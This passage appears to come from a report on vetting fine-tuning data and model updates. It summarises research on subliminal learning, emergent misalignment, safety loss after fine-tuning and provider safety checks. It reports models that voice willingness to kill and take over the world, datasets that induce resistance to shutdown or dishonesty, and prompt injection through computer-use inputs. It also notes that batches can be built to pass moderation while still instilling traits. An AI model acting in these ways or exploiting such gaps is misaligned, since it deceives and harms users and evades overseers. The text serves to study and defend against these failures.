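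The argument shows what could pass a check, which may be much worse than what usually does. A retailer that takes every application from the past twelve months has little freedom in how it combines them. But "every application" is a requirement on the whole batch, so someone has to verify that none are missing.

### The altered hiring batch

Deleting 2,000 of the second group's 3,000 successful applications leaves 1,000 hired out of 8,000. Copying can produce the same rate without deleting anything.

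| Batch | Second group: hired | Second group: all applications | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| 2,000 successful applications deleted | 1,000 | 8,000 | 12.5% |
| Each rejected application included three times | 3,000 | 24,000 | 12.5% |

Every record in the altered batches is genuine and unaltered, so all of them pass. The first group's rate is still 30%.

This can happen by accident. For example, HR might move the files of new staff out of the applicant database, and a fault in the region where most of the second group lives might lose those files before the export.

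The deletion cuts the second group's odds of being hired to a third, from 3,000:7,000 to 1,000:7,000. If the fault deleted successful applications at random, the odds fall to a third for every type of applicant in the group. If a model that estimates each applicant's chance of being hired can recognise the group, perhaps from addresses or schools, it will give a candidate who should get a 60% chance (odds of 3:2) a 33% chance (odds of 1:2).

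Combining batches can create a gap in hiring rates between groups even when each batch passes a test for one. Suppose the retailer's city branches hired half the applicants from each group, and its rural branches hired a tenth. The first group sent 8,000 applications to city branches and 2,000 to rural ones, while the second group did the reverse. In the combined data, the retailer hired 42% of the first group and 18% of the second. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A model trained on data that includes the branch can learn that the groups had equal chances at each type of branch, but a model trained without that information may learn to favor the first group.

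### Facts that no single document states

Language models can also learn something from a batch even if no single document in it contains that information. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 items about distances and compass directions between the coded cities and known ones at least 2,000 km away. A single distance fits every point on a circle around the known city, so it doesn't reveal which city the code name stands for.

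The researchers trained ten models this way and asked each one directly which cities the codes stood for. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked about typical food in a coded city, they gave the right dish a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

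Another of their experiments is closer to the hiring example, because a single coin flip has no bias, just as a single application has no hiring rate. The researchers trained the models on the results of individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models' own answers about the coins were not very accurate, but the researchers could use the probabilities the models gave to identify which coin each had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

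A developer who deletes every document that states a dangerous fact could therefore leave enough hints for a model to infer it. Treutlein and colleagues thought this unlikely with 2024 models, because a real case would need much more complex inference. Their datasets also made the task easy, with about 5,000 items on each city and no irrelevant material. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, so their conclusion may not hold for newer models.

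In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city task and some others with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They found that fine-tuning often adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever text it is processing. When they trained only one vector and left the weights unchanged, the model made the same kind of inference. They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, for example, and that training pushes the code name towards it. If so, thousands of items each give a small push in the same direction.

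Whether the model inferred the hidden cities or functions also depended heavily on the training method. When small add-ons to the weights were trained in every layer, the model learned almost nothing about them. When an add-on was trained on the same data in a single well-chosen layer, the model did infer them. An inspector with only the data could not have predicted which would happen.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a reason not to exaggerate the danger. The researchers taught two models facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as a workplace, then asked questions that required combining a new fact with something the model might already know about the real thing. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly, up from 8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 11%, up from 9%. The models recalled the new facts perfectly and could answer the question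 about the real thing on its own about two thirds of the time, but they rarely combined the two without written reasoning. A new training method raised the scores to 49% and 41%.

How much a model learns from one document can also depend on the other documents in the batch. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned more from a source if other training data agreed with it. A false document may therefore do little harm in one batch and much more in a batch that makes its source look reliable.

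### What a filter leaves behind

A model can learn about a subject even after every item on it has been removed from the training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested them on the first check in new games. In 65–68% of these games, the models' first choice among the legal replies was the move the player had made. The figure was 68–71% for models that had trained on replies to check.

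The filter had some effect. In a related experiment, a model that never trained on replies to check assigned about half its probability to illegal moves that ignored the check. But when the researchers returned the missing examples, their most advanced models reached the target level with less than 1% of the training text they would have needed from scratch, or 3–7.5% counting a warm-up phase. A small added batch can therefore restore a skill that the original developer tried to withhold. How small the batch can be depends on what the model learned earlier, which an inspector can't see in the batch.

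*Under the Influence* (2026) found something similar for facts. Removing the documents that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy on them by only 3.7 percentage points in one training corpus and 3.2 in Wikipedia. This evidence is weaker because the test was multiple choice, and a model can pick some right answers without having learned the facts.

### Adding up the effects of single items

If the effects of single items added up, a developer could estimate each one by data attribution and total the results. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether they do, using logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, and five datasets on subjects from hospital readmissions to spam. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training items, mostly by choosing items that resembled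 one another. They added up the influence of the items in each group, then removed the group, retrained the model and measured the change.

The totals put the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The totals were much less accurate at predicting the size of the effects, which they usually underestimated.

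The underestimate is easiest to see with copies of one item. Removing a single copy changes little, because the other copies still teach the model the same thing. Koh and colleagues derive a formula for removing k copies:

effect ≈ k × i / (1 − k × h)

Here i is the estimated influence of one copy, and h is the share one copy contributes to everything holding the model in place in that direction. If h is 0.01, the true effect of 10 copies is about 1.1 times the simple total k × i, and the true effect of 90 copies is 10 times the total.

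When a developer adds data, the total tends to overstate the effect instead. Overstating the effect is safer for a re-check, but it isn't guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the total had the opposite sign from a more accurate estimate. They also left open whether their findings hold for neural networks, which include all language models.

One case study used texts about chemicals and diseases that automatic rules had labeled. Each rule gave every text it covered the same label, either "causes the disease" or "does not". Rules that covered more texts had more influence on the model, partly because removing a large rule changes the balance between the two labels. More accurate rules did not have more influence, so the developer would have learned little about which rules mattered from checking the accuracy of each label.

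This is the best evidence in favour of item scores, at least for simple models. A developer can use the totals to decide which groups of data to examine first. But approval depends on thresholds, which require knowing the size of an effect. Scores also can't reveal missing data. The altered hiring batch is harmful because it no longer includes 2,000 applications, and a program can score only the 18,000 that remain.

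### Safe documents and unsafe answers

A retrieval store raises a similar problem without any training, because an answer depends on the document, the model and the question together. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A classifier labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Two models separately checked the paragraphs, and a set counted as unsafe only if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. By that standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe.

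The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were more dangerous but rare, and about 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers with retrieval came from safe documents. In one case, a model turned a document about police tracking cars with GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, although the researchers had told it to use only the documents. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it often failed to find the answer even to harmless questions.

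Requiring both judges to object probably let some unsafe paragraphs pass as safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more closely. They tested five models on 346 harmful questions in four ways: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated articles.

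Articles containing the answer made all five models more harmful. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correct harmful answers rose from 6.4% without documents to 41.3% with these articles. Articles on the same topic that lacked the answer clearly increased harmful responses only in Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the other four models, three stayed near or below their original rate and one rose slightly. Unrelated articles made all five safer, so longer input alone did not cause the increase.

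The newer study suggests that An and colleagues' general claim is too strong, since safe documents don't reliably make a model unsafe. But it supports the narrower point that an administrator can't rely on vetting documents and testing the model separately. The articles containing the answers were ordinary encyclopedia entries that many content checks would admit. Whether they caused harm depended on the question and on how the model responded to it.

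### Tests on the whole batch

Developers can test for many of these problems if they inspect the batch as a whole. For the hiring system, the easiest test is to compare the batch with the log of applications received. If the log lists 20,000 and the batch has 18,000, someone has to account for the other 2,000. The comparison also finds extra copies. It doesn't work for documents from the web, because no complete list of them exists.

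Subgroup counts are just as easy, but they can miss the problem. After the deletion, the second group still supplies 44% of the applications.

Comparing label rates, in this case hiring rates, catches it at once. A standard test divides the difference between two rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' hiring rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications, and p is the combined hiring rate. For rates of 30% and 12.5%, z is about 28, while chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. The test is much weaker for small subgroups. If a subgroup has only 50 applications, its hiring rate has to differ from 30% by about 13 percentage points for the test to detect the difference.

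A computer can also check whether each pair of features in an application is related. With 200 recorded features, there are 19,900 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, about 1,000 of these would look related by chance even if none were, so the retailer needs a stricter threshold. With 20,000 applications, it could still detect a correlation as small as about 0.03. Many features are related for good reasons, so it is more useful to check whether a correlation has changed since the original training data. Free text has no fixed list of features to compare.

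The hashes recorded during vetting also reveal exact duplicates, though not reworded ones.

The developer can compare the batch with the original training data more broadly by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing and has found no difference. Suppose the original data had the same proportions as the complete hiring batch, and the classifier uses each applicant's group and outcome. On the altered batch, the best possible AUC is only 0.547, so a developer who had set the limit at 0.55 would accept the batch even though one group's hiring rate had fallen by more than half. With this many records, a significance test would easily detect the difference, but it would also flag harmless changes, such as a new job title. Comparing the batch with the original data also can't reveal a fault that the original data already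 had.

### How many combinations there are

A batch of 20,000 items contains about 200 million pairs and about 1.3 trillion triples. Computers can handle the pairs if each comparison is simple. At a millionth of a second per comparison, the pairs take just over three minutes and the triples about 15 days. If a language model takes one second to read each combination, the pairs take more than six years of computing time and the triples about 42,000 years.

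A developer cannot test every larger combination of items. The coin experiment needed at least 122 items to distinguish two biases, and the city experiment used thousands of items for each city. The number of possible subsets of 20,000 items has 6,021 digits. A developer can test the whole batch only for a property named in advance, such as a hiring rate, which a program can compute by reading each item once.

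A test of one property can miss a problem in a closely related one. Suppose the retailer names group and age as characteristics to test, and the batch has 5,000 applications in each of these four categories.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 45% hired | 15% hired | 30% hired |
| Second group | 15% hired | 45% hired | 30% hired |
| Both groups | 30% hired | 30% hired | 30% hired |

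Hiring rates are equal across groups and across ages. The retailer sees the difference only if it tests group and age together.

### Are the named properties enough?

Defenders of data re-checks can reply that they don't need to test every combination, because regulators have already named the harms that concern them most. Discrimination law lists protected characteristics, and the FDA asks device manufacturers how sex, age, race and disease are distributed in their data. A simple comparison of hiring rates catches the altered hiring batch without a search through trillions of triples.

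For software that ranks applicants from structured records, this reply is largely right. The retailer can add tests of completeness, duplicates and hiring rates to its vetting criteria and repeat them every year. It can also test the main combinations of characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands, eight ethnic groups and disability status make 160 categories, with an average of 125 applications each. At that size, a hiring rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the retailer could detect large differences in the bigger categories but would learn little about the smallest. It would also need to know these characteristics for each applicant, and many employers don't record them all.

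The reply is much weaker for language models that train on free text. He and colleagues found that rewriting 100 harmless answers as lists made a fine-tuned model far more likely to comply with harmful requests. A program can easily count the lists in a dataset, but few developers would have thought to limit them before that experiment. Data can also pass on traits even when it has no property that a person would recognise and name. Developers can add each new danger to their tests, but He and colleagues confirmed the danger of lists by training a model and asking it harmful questions.

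## Traits passed on by data that looks harmless

Some batches of data change a model even though nobody can identify which property of the data is responsible. The best-studied cases involve text written by another model. A model trained on that text can acquire the first model's traits, such as a preference for owls, even when the text consists entirely of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

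### From numbers to owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more three-digit numbers to continue the series 378, 232, 489, 550.
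3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining requests and answers. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Computer code and written-out maths reasoning also transmitted preferences. When earlier training had made a teacher model broadly harmful, students trained on its numbers became harmful too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

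A list of three-digit numbers contains no personal data, harmful content or false statements, so it would pass the content checks developers normally run.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. A short calculation shows why shared weights could matter.

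Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let θ + d be the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any unrelated request, let J list how fast the model's output changes as each weight increases. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J · d. If the student trains to reduce half the square of this difference, its first step is

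step = η (J · d) J

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the step by d shows whether it leads towards the teacher:

step · d = η (J · d)²

A square is never negative, so the student's first training step can't move it away from the teacher's change, whatever the request was about. If one small training step made the teacher prefer owls, the student's step will normally make it prefer owls slightly more too.

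Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's weight change d is (0.3, 0.1), the gradient J of the output with respect to the weights is (2, −1), and the learning rate η is 0.1. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 0.5, so the student's step is (0.1, −0.05), and its dot product with d is 0.025. A student that started from different weights might have a J of (−1, 2). With the same output difference, its step would be (−0.05, 0.1) and the dot product would be −0.005, so it would move slightly away from the teacher's change.

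The calculation covers a single small step by a student that copies the teacher's exact output. Language models train on words over many steps, so the calculation explains why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be. Blank and colleagues note that Cloud's team saw the effect in small, simple networks after one step of plain gradient descent, which fits the calculation. In language models, they could produce it only with training programs that scale the step separately for each weight.

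### What the student learns

Blank and colleagues also looked for the trait inside the models. They calculated a steering vector the same way as a persona vector, by comparing a model's average activations when instructed to love cats with those under a neutral instruction. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model favour cats without any instruction.

They then tested whether this vector carries the preference from teacher to student. When they removed it from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on. Training had given the student a very similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the student's new preference.

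This explains how training on numbers can pass on a liking for cats. The vector makes the model mention cats, which people can recognise, and the filter removes those answers. The vector also slightly shifts which numbers the model picks, in a way specific to that model. A student that starts from the same model can match those numbers by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. In a different model, the vector for cats shifts the numbers differently. When the researchers added vectors for various traits to the OLMo model, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen models with those traits had written.

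The explanation also accounts for cases where the preference did not spread. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen did not make it name the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either. A developer could use this test to predict whether a trait will spread, but only if it already has that trait in mind. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

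### When the effect disappears

The open-model experiments mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose rank determines its size. Nief and colleagues found that animal preferences spread best at an intermediate rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. When they trained all the weights, the preferences no longer spread. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

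The effect also depended on the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal when it had the same standing instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. They think subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular settings.

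That view is well supported for open models but less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model through a supplier's online service. Nief and colleagues note that such services often use LoRA. Cloud's team got its strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method.

### Faithful paraphrases

Numbers are unusual training data, and a developer could ban them. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases of ordinary sentences instead. They told the teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software without changing their meaning. A second model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words linked to the animal.

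They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. In a second experiment, the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table gives the rise in preference over the comparison copy, in percentage points.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
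|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

Students trained on text that insulted dolphins came to like dolphins almost as much as students trained on text about other things. To see whether the teacher had softened the insults, the researchers had another model check 4,000 paraphrases for each combination of animal and type of sentence. They found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the meaning in only about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so both models could have missed small shifts in tone.

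This result is more troubling for a data re-check than the one with numbers, because a reviewer who compared each paraphrase with its original would correctly pass nearly all of them. But only two of the five animals showed a large effect, and the teacher and student were always the same small model.

### Can attribution find the responsible items?

Data attribution estimates an item's effect on the model, whatever the item means, so it might identify harmful data that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three gradient methods in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (September 2026), using three models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and three animals for each model. They ranked the number sequences by their estimated contribution to the preference for an animal, then trained separate students on the top tenth and the bottom tenth. If a ranking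 is good, the student trained on the top tenth should have a much stronger preference for the animal than the other student.

The rankings of whole sequences were unreliable. They worked fairly well on a Qwen model, poorly on a Llama model, and hardly at all on OLMo except when the animal was a dog. Even the best method, EK-FAC, which approximates the influence function, gave no detectable difference in three of the nine combinations.

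Results improved when the researchers scored individual tokens and trained the student only on the chosen ones. EK-FAC then separated the students in every combination, by 0.25 to 1.3 times the effect of the full dataset. The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens scattered over many sequences, so averaging over a sequence dilutes it. A developer who accepts or rejects whole items can't use this improvement.

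A re-check also faces the obstacle that limited the gradient test on insecure code. The animal-preference scores came from a model that had already acquired the preference, and the researchers specified which animal to look for. A developer with a new batch has neither such a model nor the name of the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) are more hopeful in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* because they found that the gradients of such data align with the teacher's steering vector, but a developer would need to know that vector to make the comparison.

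### Insecure code

In emergent misalignment, the training items contain a visible fault, but the resulting harm is largely unrelated to it. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on answers that contained insecure code, although the requests had not asked for insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model's answers to unrelated questions expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

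They add that the best-known figure, about 20%, overstates how often the model gave harmful answers. It comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was only 6%.

A code scanner, which searches programs for known security holes, could flag many of the training items, and the batch would fail if the vetting criteria forbade insecure code. But the scanner would report something like an unprotected database query, which would lead a reader to expect a model that writes unsafe programs, not one that threatens people. The flags also can't separate dangerous batches from safe ones. *Follow the Gradient* reports that models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material did not become broadly harmful, but a scanner that checks only the code would flag that batch too.

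Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found it across model families, sizes and training methods. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs. Each of those two has more than 200 billion weights. Three other models showed it in one run. The type of data may explain part of the disagreement, since some earlier studies found that bad medical advice had a stronger effect than insecure code. Researchers also disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

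Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training and found that the harm usually appeared late. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping training sooner is therefore a practical remedy. Because the same batch can produce an acceptable or a harmful model depending on how long training lasts, checking the batch alone can't show whether the update is safe.

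### Old bird names

In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names. The models took on the persona of someone in the 19th century, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that even benign data can shift a model's identity.

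An old bird name is harmless, and a historian would call it correct for its time. A reviewer applying a strict accuracy rule might reject it, but would worry only that the model might use obsolete names. One plausible explanation is that a single old name could appear in a modern book, whereas a long list of them, with no modern names, looks like a 19th-century text. If so, the cause is a property of the whole dataset, which checking items one at a time can't limit.

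Reading a whole batch of data is a weak safeguard against such effects, even when specialists do it. Ye and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers datasets with known side effects and asked them to pick a side effect of each from eight possibilities. Many datasets caused several of the eight, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. Models may still become useful assistants for this task.

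People can also build data on purpose so that every item passes moderation while the batch still gives the model a trait they want.

### Vetting the model that wrote the data

Since inspecting the text doesn't reveal the traits it passes on, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where the data came from and testing the model that generated it. A data re-check can do both. The signed list of hashes can include the name and version of the model that wrote each item, and the vetting criteria can require that model to be approved, which an item-level check can enforce.

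The record must also include the instructions the model received and any fine-tuning it underwent before it wrote the data. In the paraphrase experiment, the teacher was an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano, and its preference for dolphins came from a few sentences of instructions. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 nano without those instructions would have found nothing unusual.

Suppose the hiring system's vendor fine-tunes a language model to rank applicants, and has a chatbot summarise each application first. The chatbot's instructions happen to include praise for candidates from large companies. If the chatbot and the ranking model come from the same original model, the summaries might pass that preference on to the ranking model even if each one is accurate. Nobody has tested this case, but the vendor can guard against it with little effort by giving the chatbot pairs of applications that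 differ only in the size of the previous employer and asking it to choose.

Testing the teacher, like testing any model, finds only the traits that testers look for. Even if 300 answers show no sign of a trait, it could still appear in 1% of answers, by the rule of three. For much of the data, nobody can tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Applicants, for example, use chatbots to write their letters and rarely mention it.

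A developer can also choose a teacher from a different model family, which removes the shared starting point. This should help against the pure form of subliminal learning, but it has gaps:

- A new name doesn't guarantee a new starting point. Blank and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo, one of them trained to reason at length, and found that each version's vectors helped it predict the other's output.
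- Preferences can pass between different models when the requests cover a wide range of subjects, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Gisler and colleagues add that such data still contained hints of the trait after filtering, so a content check has some chance of finding them.
- Other side effects don't depend on a shared start. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 synthetic datasets with side effects on a small Qwen model, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models they tried, including two from the Llama family.

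The remaining option is to test the student. If it will run with standing instructions, the evaluators need to test it with those same instructions, because in the wolf experiment the preference largely disappeared without them.

### From animal preferences to commercial updates

Researchers use animal preferences because they are easy to measure and changing them does no harm. This probably doesn't exaggerate the danger, because Cloud's team transmitted harmful behaviour in the same way. The training method is a better reason to doubt how widely the results apply. A developer that retrains all the weights of a large model on mixed data is far from the conditions in which subliminal learning appeared in open models. A customer who fine-tunes a small add-on on text from the same supplier's model is much closer to them.

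Batches in these experiments are also unusually uniform. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites the objection that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. This objection is reasonable for a general-purpose model with a huge and varied training set, but weaker for a company that fine-tunes on one kind of document, since its batch is narrow too.

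Most of the follow-up work on subliminal learning used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the effect grows or shrinks in the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. A company that tests its data on a small model first to save money could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

A retailer that retrains a hiring model on structured records faces little risk from subliminal learning, because no other model wrote the records. The retailer's old model did influence them by ranking the applicants, but a test of the whole batch can find the resulting bias in the hiring rates.

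The best evidence that ordinary-looking data can spoil a commercial update comes from Claude Opus 4.7, a model released by the AI company Anthropic. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made the model more dishonest, and that this was discovered after release. The finding shaped the training of the next version, Opus 4.8. The case did not involve subliminal learning or an animal preference, and it occurred at a developer with large resources for testing.

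Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 compares the model with its predecessors. Other models probed each version in about 2,600 simulated investigations, and a judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of them. In a separate test with 14 cases, however, it was easier to mislead with malicious instructions hidden in what it saw while operating a computer. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.14% of the time when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.46% for Opus 4.7.

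## Testing the updated model instead of the data

Companies that fine-tune models for customers already scan the customer's data before training and test the trained model before the customer can use it. A developer that vets its own data can do the same, but it has to decide what the model test should measure.

### Two checks in commercial fine-tuning

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure on Azure, the cloud service where customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models. Software first scans the uploaded file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. The customer pays nothing for the failed job and can correct the file and try again.

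If the file passes, Microsoft trains the model and then simulates conversations with it. If too many replies contain harmful content in any of the four categories, the customer can't deploy the model, and Microsoft waives the charge for the training run. Microsoft tells the customer which categories the model failed in and suggests reviewing the training data, but doesn't identify the items responsible.

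OpenAI tests models that customers train on its own service in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, the test covers 13 categories, including threats, instructions for illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own limit on failed examples, and OpenAI blocks a model that exceeds any of these limits.

The data scan catches openly harmful items, but it would probably pass the harmless lists that made Llama-2 comply with harmful requests in the experiment by He and colleagues. A test of the trained model can catch when it has stopped refusing such requests, because it measures the model's replies, whatever caused them. Neither company's test is likely to catch a hiring model that ranks one group too low, since both look for harmful text and a ranking contains none. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations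 as well, to make sure the model suits their use.

Customers have complained about both stages. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) reports that Azure's scan rejected a company's file for violence, although the company needed violent examples to build a classifier. The company had permission to loosen Azure's ordinary content filters, but Microsoft doesn't let customers change the thresholds for fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that OpenAI blocked a file as unsafe even though the customer had run every item through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting and it had flagged nothing.

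In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports training two models on the same dataset with the same settings. The first passed OpenAI's test, but the second failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Nobody has verified these reports, but they point to a weakness in relying on a supplier's test. The supplier can change the test at any time, whereas a re-check needs criteria that stay fixed after approval.

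Fewer customers will have access to these services in future. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. In a February blog post, Microsoft (2026) was still showing developers how to fine-tune GPT-4.1. A company that moves to an open model and trains it on its own computers will have to run both checks itself.

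### Safety loss in public fine-tunes

Many companies download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and compared them with Meta's chat version. Their safety score combines five public sets of harmful requests and attacks. Seven of the eight models scored lower than Meta's version, and the average loss was 4.9 points out of 100.

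That average includes a 17.5-point loss, the largest, from the raw model that Meta later trained into the chat version, so it had no safety training to lose. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and results range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. A model altered to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points, which suggests that the alteration worked poorly or that the score is not very sensitive. Four models related to Qwen3-1.7B showed no loss of safety on average.

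Han and Takahashi chose these models by hand from about 2,700 candidates, favouring well-documented ones and deliberately including some unsafe ones. Their results show that public fine-tunes can lose safety, but a sample chosen this way can't give a reliable estimate of how many do.

Some narrow updates hardly affect refusals. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,000 medical exam questions and gave each model 720 unsafe requests. Between 1.4% and 2.1% of the decisions to refuse or comply changed, in both directions, while rerunning the original models changed 0.3% to 1.0%. Qi and colleagues found far greater damage after training on Alpaca, possibly because Alpaca teaches models to write helpful answers to all kinds of requests, while the medical training taught only which letter to choose.

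### What average accuracy hides

An update can preserve a model's refusals and average accuracy but change its answers to many questions. Usama and Qadir tested the medical update of Qwen on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. Accuracy on questions outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would approve the update.

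However, the model had changed 9.9% of its answers to those questions. Based on the published percentages, 10,000 questions outside medicine would split roughly as follows.

| Change in the answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 440 |
| From right to wrong | 330 |
| From one wrong answer to another | 220 |
| All changes | 990 |

The first two rows nearly cancel out in the average, and the third doesn't affect it. But a user whose question falls in the second row used to get a right answer and now gets a wrong one.

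Usama and Qadir found the same pattern in ten public fine-tunes. Each had changed between 6% and 14% of the original model's answers, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. A version of Llama adapted to Russian changed 14.1% of its answers to English questions, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

The usual test set can make this harder to notice. OpenAI advises customers to hold back part of the data they collected for training and test the model on it. This is a good way to check whether the model has learned its task, but a customer who collected only medical questions will test only medical questions and won't see how the model's answers to other questions have changed.

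### Declared scope and leakage

Usama and Qadir propose to measure the changes outside the task directly, in four steps:

1. Before training, the developer writes down the declared scope, the kinds of input on which the update is meant to change the model's answers. It publishes a hash of this description, so that nobody can alter it later.
2. The developer trains the updated model.
3. It runs the old and new versions on the same random sample of ordinary inputs.
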